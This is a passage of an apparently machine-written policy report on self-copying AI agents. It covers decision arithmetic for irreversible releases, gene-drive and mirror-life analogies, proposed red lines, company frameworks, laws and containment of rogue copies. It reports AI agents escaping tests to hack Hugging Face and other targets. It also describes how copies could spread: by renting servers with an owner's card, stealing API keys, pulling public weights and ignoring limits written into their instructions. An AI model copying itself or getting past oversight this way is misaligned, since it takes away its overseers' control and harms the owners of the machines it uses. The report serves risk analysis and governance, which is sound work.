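At a risk of 1%, the irreversible release has an expected value of 4.9. Someone who compared it only with never releasing would go ahead, and would lose 3 in expected value by not waiting. The same mistake is possible at any risk between 0.4% and about 2%. Below 0.4%, releasing at once is right even if nobody can undo it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a similar rule for business, that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of what the firm would learn by waiting.

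Real tests miss things. Suppose a year of testing catches an unsafe system with probability d and never raises a false alarm. At a 5% risk, with an irreversible loss, testing the system and releasing it if it passes is worth

7.5 − 25(1 − d)

which is 5 if the tests catch 90% of unsafe systems, zero if they catch 70%, and −5 if they catch half. With tests that weak, it would be better not to release at all. Poor tests can do harm if people treat a pass as permission, and Ofria's Avida programs, which stopped copying quickly only while he was testing them, are a warning of how a test can go wrong.

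Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. Some knowledge about self-copying agents will arrive that way, for example from laboratory tests against monitored networks. But perhaps nobody can find out how long copies last on the open internet without releasing some. When the irreversible step is the only way to learn, waiting has no option value, and the choice is whether to release at all. The most useful experiments provide evidence about spread and can still be stopped.

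*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the general rule holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but fails under some assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption. The rule is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a model's weights is nearly all-or-nothing.

### Penalties and recalls after the fact

Much of product safety depends on fixing problems after they appear. A car maker can recall a faulty model because it can trace the cars, but defenders might never find every rogue copy of an AI agent.

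The prospect of fines and liability can give a company a reason to prevent harm, but no company can pay more than it owns. At a 5% risk, a company that could lose at most 40 expects to lose at most 2 by releasing now, no more than it would lose by waiting. A company with less than 40 to lose would therefore release at once, even though the expected result for everyone together is −15.5. A very large company has more at stake, but a victim would still have to prove whose copy did the damage, which is hard when thousands of people have the weights. Fines and liability are less likely to deter criminals, who mostly expect not to pay at all.

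Courts are also slow. The appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction more than two years after he released his worm. By then the worm was long gone, but persistent copies of an AI agent might still be doing damage when a court ruled.

Learning from accidents has the same weakness. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. Each crash was over by the time they learned from it. Suppose developers make 14 releases, each with a 5% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one is unsafe is 51%. If each safe release brings 10 units of benefit and a failure does 20 units of harm, two safe releases make up for the failure, and everyone knows more than before. If the failure does 500 units of harm, making up for it takes 50 safe releases.

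Developers can learn from near misses with much less harm than from disasters. OpenAI learned a great deal about its agents from the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't leave a population of copies behind, as far as anyone has reported. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, observe that safety engineering has tended to become a priority only after a well-publicised disaster, but for self-copying agents it would have to become a priority after a near miss.

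### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can easily control a new technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little early on because a young technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only once people use it on a large scale. Self-copying agents could pose the same problem. If Crawley and Tanaka are right about collaboration, a test on 16 agents can't rule out growth in a group of 500.

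With most technologies, control weakens gradually. Cities and jobs came to depend on cars over decades, and a government could still ban cars if it accepted the disruption. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model the same day. But developers know more before release than the dilemma suggests, because laboratories can already measure how often agents copy themselves and where they fail.

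Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct if they turned out to be mistakes, rather than relying on better forecasting. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly advises regulators who know little about an irreversible harm to keep an "option" to prevent it later, which might mean accepting slower growth or extra monitoring. In the worked example, a way to make the release reversible would raise the best available result from 7.5 to 8.5 for a developer that could wait instead, so it would be worth up to 1 to that developer. It would be worth up to 8.5 to a developer that had to release now or never.

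### Gene drives

Biologists have faced a similar decision about gene drives. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of a parent's offspring can inherit, whereas an ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing to each one. Modern drives carry the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell then repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome. Researchers hope to use drives to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes or make them unable to carry the parasite.

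Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for a rare drive to spread:

f(1 + P) > 1

P is the chance that the cell copies the drive successfully, and f is how well carriers reproduce compared with ordinary animals. The left-hand side is in effect the drive's reproduction number, R. Laboratories had reported values of P between 0.37 and 0.99, so a drive that reduced its carriers' fitness by 10% would have an R of about 1.2 to 1.8. In the group's simulations, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. One migrant every two generations was usually enough to carry it to a neighbouring population.

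The World Health Organization's guidance for genetically modified mosquitoes recommends testing in stages, first in the laboratory, then in small confined trials, then in larger open ones. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) adapts this plan for gene drives that can spread from a few insects. It puts most weight on the safety decision at the end of laboratory testing, because a drive might be very hard to remove once it was established outdoors. It treats everything after that decision as one series of growing releases.

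Another approach is to build a drive that runs out. Esvelt and Gemmell describe a "daisy drive", a chain of parts, each of which makes the next one spread. Nothing makes the first part spread, so it gradually disappears from the population, followed by the second, and so on until the drive stops. Esvelt had once suggested using ordinary self-spreading drives for conservation, a suggestion that he and Gemmell call a mistake.

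Researchers debated the two approaches in 2025. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, called for prompt trials of self-spreading gene drives at isolated sites. Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, replied that such a release "isn't a trial – it's deployment". Researchers have convincingly demonstrated only one recall method, a second drive that overwrites the first, and Esvelt doubts that it would restore public trust. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”*, answered that mosquitoes on the proposed islands are genetically isolated even from those on neighbouring islands, and that researchers would learn little about the self-spreading drive from a trial of a localised one.

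Esvelt has the better argument on containment. Genetic isolation shows that mosquitoes rarely cross the water on their own, but people can carry them, just as people smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand. Lanzaro and Kormos reply that saboteurs could carry localised mosquitoes too, but a drive that runs out would do much less damage. Their case is stronger on what a trial would teach, since James and colleagues also say that a self-limiting version can't interact with its environment in exactly the same way. For now, the cautious side is prevailing. Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, from UA.News. The research project Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials by 2030, but Burkina Faso has ended its work there.

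A model that a company offers only as a service is somewhat like a localised drive, because copies that depend on it stop when the company withdraws it. Publishing the weights is more like releasing a self-spreading drive. A developer could therefore offer the service first and watch how agents behave. Like a trial of a localised drive, this would be incomplete, because it wouldn't show what happens once anyone can train the model not to refuse. A limit written into an agent's instructions, such as "make no more than three generations", is much weaker than a daisy drive, because an agent can rewrite or ignore its instructions, while a mosquito can't rewrite its own genes.

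### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and predators recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, a group that included two Nobel laureates warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. The group recommended against research aimed at creating them unless evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

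*The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) says that some of the group, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had worked towards mirror life themselves. It also mentions a $3 million American grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away, and *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) argues that this lead time is valuable because governments can set up safeguards before anyone needs them. Countermeasures are a poor substitute, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) treats them only as a limited fallback.

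The advice on mirror bacteria is stricter than the advice on gene drives, mainly because people would give up little by following it. A ban on creating the bacteria would still allow most of the hoped-for uses, which need only mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. United Nations University rates the risk from these molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

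Self-copying AI differs from both technologies in ways that affect the decision.

| | Gene-drive mosquitoes | Mirror bacteria | Self-copying AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they exist? | In laboratories | No | In tests, some with weights that anyone can download |
| What would people lose by never releasing them? | Perhaps the best chance of eliminating malaria in Africa | Very little | Little from banning uncontrolled copies, a great deal from banning all capable agents |
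| How could people undo a release? | Overwrite the drive with another | No proven method | Shut down or clean every machine that runs a copy |

Scientists hope to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, but it is too late to prevent the invention of self-copying AI. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the 2024 warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria. Many companies, however, are competing to build better AI agents. Self-copying also can't be separated from other AI abilities as clearly as mirror life can be from mirror molecules, because it seems to come with general skill at running computers. Developers can still decide which weights to publish, what access to give an agent and whether to run a replication experiment.

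Software is safer than the biological cases in some ways. Defenders can sometimes repair a flaw on millions of machines within days, much faster than animals evolve resistance to a disease, and a copy stops when its machine loses power. But agents on good processors could copy themselves within an hour and change their methods in response to the defence. The biological cases are therefore useful for working out the order in which to make decisions, but not for estimating how likely a disaster is.

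### What delay can cost

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Lanzaro and Kormos warned in August 2025 that doing nothing new risked another 600,000 deaths from malaria that year, and Esvelt agrees that any unnecessary delay is a moral catastrophe. The OECD points out that benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For example, requiring every data centre to install special equipment would waste money if the danger turned out to be small.

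The worked example can include such losses. Suppose a safe release is worth 1,000 instead of 10, and a year's delay forfeits a tenth of that. The other numbers stay the same, including the irreversible loss of 500. Releasing now is worth

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 500 = 925

and waiting is worth 0.95 × 900 − 2 = 853. Releasing now is better, even though nobody could undo it.

Whether a delay is justified depends on what it holds up. A developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private for another year still provides most of the benefit. The delay mainly harms people who can't use the service, such as researchers who need to examine the weights or hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. Stopping all work on capable agents would forgo far more, perhaps including medical discoveries, so it would need a correspondingly stronger justification.

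### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, objects that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss, even an hour spent in a queue, is in a sense irreversible. He separates two more useful meanings: option value, and the loss of something unique, such as a species, that no amount of money can replace.

The objection defeats any rule that sorts actions into reversible and irreversible and bans the irreversible ones. It only slightly weakens the argument from option value, which needs only an estimate of the loss. At the 5% risk in the original example, waiting is better when the loss is above 40. A release should therefore go ahead if undoing it would mean a loss of 30, and wait if the loss would be 60, although neither release is strictly permanent. Better clean-up methods could therefore justify earlier releases. The second meaning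 of irreversibility applies to outcompetition that ends in human extinction, since nothing would compensate people for that, but it hardly applies to a botnet that wastes money for decades.

### Small chances of enormous harm

If the possible loss is large enough, the same arithmetic seems to justify waiting for almost any reason. With a loss of a billion, waiting is better whenever the risk is above two in a billion, and no realistic test could show that a system is that safe.

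Critics have long made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle. Its mild form is hard to dispute. As Sunstein (2002) recounts in *The Paralyzing Principle*, the 1992 Rio Declaration states that where "serious or irreversible damage" threatens, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form demands regulation unless somebody proves that an activity is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls this form "literally paralyzing" because inaction and regulation both create risks, so the principle would forbid both. A ban on open-weight models, for instance, might leave defenders without tools for finding rogue copies.

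Option value avoids part of this problem because waiting is worthwhile only if what people learn could change their decision. If no test could distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from zero, a year of testing would be a waste. The argument also works best for the harms with the most evidence behind them. Copying, breaking into systems, and surviving on neglected machines have all happened separately. A persistent population of copies that did all three and committed fraud would be costly, which can justify spending money on prevention without assuming extinction.

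The objection has no complete answer in the case of extinction. Nobody can measure the probability, so multiplying it by an enormous loss gives a number with little evidence behind it. But ignoring the risk would also be a mistake. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues for special care with worst cases, partly because people can underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability, and partly because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only much later. This seems a good reason to investigate such risks and take cheap precautions, but a much weaker reason to give up large and well-understood benefits.

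### Rivals who release anyway

A developer that waits may achieve nothing if a competitor releases a similar system. Suppose the competitor does so with probability r during the year, and its system has exactly the same flaw, if there is one. In the original example, counting costs and benefits to everyone, waiting is then worth

7.5 − 25r

compared with −15.5 for releasing now. Waiting is better unless the competitor's release is more than 92% certain, and even if it is completely certain, waiting loses only 2. If the two systems had unrelated flaws, the case for waiting would be stronger, because a second release would add a second risk. The developer itself might still lose customers by waiting. That explains why companies hurry, but it doesn't make hurrying good for everyone else.

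The number of competitors matters more than the behaviour of any one of them. With nine rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing, there is a 61% chance that at least one does. Waiting is then worth about −7.8, compared with 7.5 without rivals, though it is still better than releasing. Think Global Health argues similarly that scientists' self-restraint is not enough in the case of mirror bacteria, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible. If six of the nine rivals made a binding agreement to wait, the chance of a release would fall to 27% and the value of waiting would rise to about 0.7.

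## Which laws, company rules and defences address self-copying AI?

A binding agreement between rival developers would need a rule on what none of them may release. Scientists have proposed such a rule for self-copying AI, but no government has adopted it. The main AI laws apply mostly to companies that train very large models, and some of the duties apply only after someone is hurt. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself most reliably in Palisade's tests, is probably too small for any of these laws to cover.

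### Proposed red lines

Chinese and Western scientists proposed five limits on AI at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their models could not cross the line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proof. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and would make a country's access to global markets depend on having matching rules.

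The wording is very strict in one respect, because it concerns what a system *can* do. A model that can copy itself crosses the line even if it never does. Eleven of the 32 systems in Fudan's test would have crossed it. Taken literally, the words "and assistance" would also forbid a harmless arrangement in which a company lets its agent add servers by itself, since the company approves the copies but doesn't help to make them. Yet the rule may not cover an agent that installs a different model. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on another machine, it neither copied itself nor created a new system as capable as itself.

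Tests for such a rule already exist. The Recursive Replication task in RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute, checks whether an agent can set up copies across a network and whether those copies can do the same. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because the same model might have succeeded with a better scaffold.

In September 2025, a broader appeal, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates as well as scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Fast Company South Africa (2025) gives "self-replication without oversight" as one possible red line and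 says developers would have to prove in advance that their systems wouldn't cross it. "Oversight" is a more workable condition than "approval and assistance" because a company would comply if it watched its agent's copies and could stop them.

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have no such agreement. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, the Secretary-General described what "any future agreement" should achieve, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Neither statement is binding for now.

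### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once treated self-replication as a danger sign that called for special precautions, but each has since given it a lower priority or removed it from its rules.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, made early signs of self-replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint, which called for more evaluation but no automatic safeguards. According to the website Live in the Future, version 3.0 removed the checkpoint completely in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, one is about automated research, and one is about AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more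 likely. The sabotage threshold might cover a Claude model that copied itself around Anthropic's servers to escape monitoring, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a customer's agent that left forty copies on rented servers.

Under its first framework, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy", which included surviving and replicating without much human help. In April 2025 it moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of research categories, which are areas that might cause severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's promise to hold back a very capable model until it has adequate safeguards applies only to tracked areas, such as cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company can't rely on defending only against moves it can describe in detail, least of all with autonomous replication. That objection looks stronger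 now that Palisade and the Toronto group have described the moves in considerable detail.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had the most precise definition of self-copying AI. Its first version, from May 2024, included a level for models that could acquire resources on their own and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The 2025 versions dropped that level but added others for models that might undermine human control.

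The companies had some reason to do this. Models that are generally good at running computers can also copy themselves, so a threshold based on copying would now catch many ordinary models, including some that anyone can download. The remaining categories also cover part of the danger, because an agent that has to break into a machine before copying itself needs hacking skills, which OpenAI tracks. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and that the company paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. But an agent can also copy itself without hacking, for example by renting a server with its owner's credit card.

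The older frameworks also focused on what happens when a company releases a model, but the Hugging Face agents escaped during a test. OpenAI responded by strengthening monitoring and containment throughout training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). This is probably more useful against accidental copying than restoring the old category would be.

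All of these promises are voluntary. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and admits of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The worked example in the previous section suggests that waiting is often still worthwhile when a rival might release, but a company that waits bears the loss itself.

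### What the laws require before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk" from their frontier models. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A model that evades the control of its developer or user counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers therefore have to consider a large-scale loss of control, but not a few thousand copies that fund themselves through small frauds. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy, so that policy doesn't fully describe what the company does under the law.

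New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report an escape of model weights if it clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been harmed. New York later rewrote much of the act to match California's law, so the final version probably has the same gap.

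The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risk of AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). An official code of practice explains how they can comply. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication as one possible source. A company that follows the code must therefore assess the risk of copying before any harm occurs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and the initial list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act, but they can show that they comply in another way.

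Both California and the EU decide which models to cover largely by how much computing went into training. A common estimate is six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the total was

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

California's threshold is 17 times this figure. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, nearly twice this figure. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only case by case. These thresholds are poorly suited to self-copying, because a model that needs less computing can run on more of the world's machines. They do make sense for dangers that only the largest models pose, and they spare small developers a lot of paperwork.

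No bill on the subject has become law in the US Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule is the most relevant to accidental self-copying, since a company couldn't escape responsibility for a rogue copy by showing that nobody had asked for it. To be compensated, though, a victim would have to show whose model it was, and the company would have to be able to pay.

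### The dispute over open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and both sides of the dispute over open weights accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that two dozen companies and organisations signed in July, concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land (2026). It followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to. It also reports that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against some Chinese laboratories.

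The signatories argue that open models let universities and small firms use advanced AI without training their own, keep prices down, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also think openness improves security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. Outsiders can also find faults in an open model that a company might miss or hide in a closed one. Closed models, they write, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Three days before the letter's date, OpenAI had disclosed an example of this, in which its own closed models attacked Hugging Face, one of the signatories.

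Research on self-copying also supports the letter. The experiments at Fudan, Palisade and Toronto all used open-weight models, since outsiders can't move Claude's or GPT's weights from one machine to another. Without open weights, the public would know far less about whether AI agents can copy themselves, and would mostly have to rely on what the companies say.

In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei argued for testing because guardrails on open models are hard to maintain, nobody can monitor how people use the models, and their release is permanent. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle such questions. He opposes a general ban, because criminals would ignore a rule that stopped American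 businesses from using Chinese models. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in August, he accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but argued that open models only partly solve this, since people still need processors to run them.

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its business. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) points out that the only open model to complete Anthropic's replication test was GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, a Chinese company that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. The article argues that Amodei never has to ask for a ban if his company's research gradually builds the case for restricting open models.

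Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models, and free alternatives push its prices down. But signatories such as Nvidia and Dell have interests too, since they sell the hardware on which companies run open models. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, took the opposite side from Anthropic. Whether the finding is true doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and the Toronto researchers, who don't sell a closed model, had already shown an open one spreading through a network.

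It is harder to decide what a test of an open model should measure. If examiners test the model as published, it may pass because it refuses to copy itself, although anyone can later train the refusals away. If they remove the refusals first, nearly every capable open model will fail, and the testing requirement effectively becomes a ban. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make dangerous abilities easier to separate from the rest of a model. These methods could help prevent models from assisting with biological weapons, which depend on specialised knowledge, but they are much less promising for preventing self-copying, which uses the same skills as ordinary server administration.

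A reasonable compromise would be to judge each release by how much it adds to what people can already download. A new model that copied itself about as often as Qwen3.6-27B would add little danger, and blocking its release would forgo real benefits. A model that could do on one cheap processor what now takes GLM-5.2 would add much more danger, which would justify delaying its release while defenders prepared. Such a rule would still need China's cooperation, as Amodei acknowledges, because the most capable small models now come from there.

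### The first escape

Once a copy gets out, the developer may be the only one who knows. Companies can make an escape less likely by guarding the model's weights. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) describes requiring several people to approve access to the weights, keeping central logs, and planting fake weight files that would set off an alarm if accessed. The plans were explicitly non-binding, though the company said many such controls were already in place. These controls would help against a full copy of Claude, but not against a personality copy or an agent that installed Qwen instead.

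The law then relies on companies to report what happened. Whether they must do so depends on how each rule defines an incident.

| Rule | When a company must report a rogue copy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | If it causes death or injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it; also if the model deceived its developer to get round controls and this materially raised the risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
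| New York, RAISE Act | Probably in much the same cases | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | If the model's weights get out, whether or not this hurts anyone, or if the model carries out a serious cyberattack | 5 days |

California would therefore not require a report if a rogue copy stole a few million dollars, or if it simply kept running without any deception. The EU code treats an escape as an incident in itself, but its definition might not cover a personality copy on a rented server, because the weights stay where they are.

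The deadlines are also long compared with the time copies might take to multiply. Anthropic's October study predicted a slow replicator with a doubling time of days. The table shows how much a population would grow by the deadline if nobody interfered.

| Deadline | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 28 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 72 hours | 2 times | 6 times |
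| 5 days | 3 times | 20 times |
| 15 days | 32 times | 7,400 times |

The reporting period normally starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it to its own agents. Any copies doubling every three days would have multiplied eightfold in that time, before the reporting period began. Copies on good processors might need an hour per attempt, so every deadline in the table would be too late to affect the first outbreak.

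A late report could still help other companies check whether their own agents are doing the same thing, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and help defenders learn what to look for next time. A short first warning followed by a full report would serve both purposes better than one deadline does. The warning would also have to reach cloud companies and internet providers quickly, since a state office can't delete anything itself.

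Companies don't always disclose incidents, either. European Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their July incidents before going public. In early September, however, Fortune reported that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* mentions six further incidents that OpenAI flagged that month.

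The July incidents may become the first real test of the European rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their answers to its questions. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that the Commission received those answers on 24 November and wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

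The proceedings would concern hacking, as neither company has reported any copying. They matter for self-copying because the agents escaped during internal tests, and the AI Act exempts some research before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the companies successfully claimed the exemption, EU law might not cover a replication experiment that escaped from a laboratory, which is perhaps the most likely way for a first accident to happen.

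### Early spread

After an escape, the developer matters less than whoever controls the machines that the copies need. Cloud companies can close accounts, internet providers can cut off infected customers, and software makers can fix flaws. These measures need not be specific to AI, so they also apply to copies of models that no AI law covers.

Identity checks on people who rent powerful processors would make it harder for a rogue copy to rent them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The rule would not cover domestic customers, and a copy using its owner's account or a stolen identity would pass the check. Anthropic worries about copies that become good at stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to pay for a model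 or a server, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). Spending limits and keys that expire quickly would help. They cost companies little and would also stop an agent from starting dozens of copies by mistake.

Companies can detect full copies of an AI moving across their networks by the size of the transfer. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would make an attacker conspicuous. An alarm for unusually large transfers is cheap, and few companies would need a law to make them install one. It would miss agents that downloaded the weights from a public model library, as some of Palisade's agents did.

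Repairing flaws works differently, because it takes targets away from every copy at once. Suppose copies try machines at random, and owners secure a share h of the machines that the copies could otherwise have entered. R then falls to R(1 − h), and growth stops once

h > 1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use this formula to work out how many people need a vaccine. If R is 1.5, securing a third of the vulnerable machines is enough. If R is 3, it takes two thirds, and at 72, the top of the range given earlier for servers, it takes nearly 99%. Hardening therefore works well against slow copies on household devices but poorly, by itself, against fast copies on servers. It would also slow an agent less than the formula suggests if the agent quickly recognised secure machines and moved on.

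Household devices are hard to secure because their owners rarely update them and their makers often don't provide updates. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices and required manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates. The law applies to whoever makes, imports or sells the device. It would have done little about the weakness in Anthropic's test, an open control interface that required no password. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, requiring products to be secure by default and manufacturers to fix flaws, but its main duties aren't due to apply until December 2027. Neither law does much to secure the millions of cheap TV boxes people already own.

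For those, internet providers are the best hope. Quarantining infected devices worked well against Mirai, and it works even if a device's maker has gone out of business. Providers have little reason to do it, though, since they pay for the support calls while other people get most of the benefit. A government could pay them to do it or require it. That seems one of the better ways to spend money on this problem, because it would also reduce ordinary botnets, which already do damage every day.

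Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher Bonifacic interviewed, expects AI to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than produce new kinds of attack. If he is right, governments mostly need to do familiar things faster and more thoroughly. Copies running on good processors may be an exception, because they could change their methods faster than defenders could fix flaws.

### Copies that stay

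Anthropic, quoted in The Indian Express, predicts "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, and advises preparing for lasting replicators. The company adds that slow replicators would be an early sign of faster and more aggressive ones. Defenders could watch for the slow ones with decoy machines, which security companies already leave on the internet to attract malware. Decoys that look like cheap devices with enough memory for a small model could show when the first copies arrive and how they change.

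The police need legal authority to delete established copies from other people's machines. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge issue a warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. The FBI used such warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 American computers, in an operation led by French police and made public in January 2025. A similar operation could remove rogue copies from hijacked machines. But the rule applies to computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation. A copy running on a server it rents has damaged nothing, so the police would have to show some other crime or persuade the hosting company to act.

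The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is the main legal tool for reaching machines in other countries. Its members keep contact points open day and night for urgent requests, but China and Russia have not joined. Investigators can work around a few uncooperative countries when a botnet takes orders from central servers, as they did with Emotet, because the servers may be in countries that cooperate. Self-copying agents don't need central servers, and copies in a country that ignored requests could keep reinfecting machines elsewhere. International agreements are therefore more likely to limit the number of copies than to eliminate them.

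No government appears to have published a plan specifically for rogue AI copies. National cybersecurity agencies would presumably treat an outbreak as malware, which is a sensible start because they know how to share warnings and coordinate repairs. A plan would also have to address problems that ordinary malware rarely raises. For instance, it would need to give someone the authority to ask a model library to take down weights that thousands of legitimate users depend on, and to fund repeated clean-ups for years after the public had lost interest. The hardest cases would be copies whose owners want to keep them, because malware law offers little guidance when a copy has permission to be there and hasn't yet done anything illegal.
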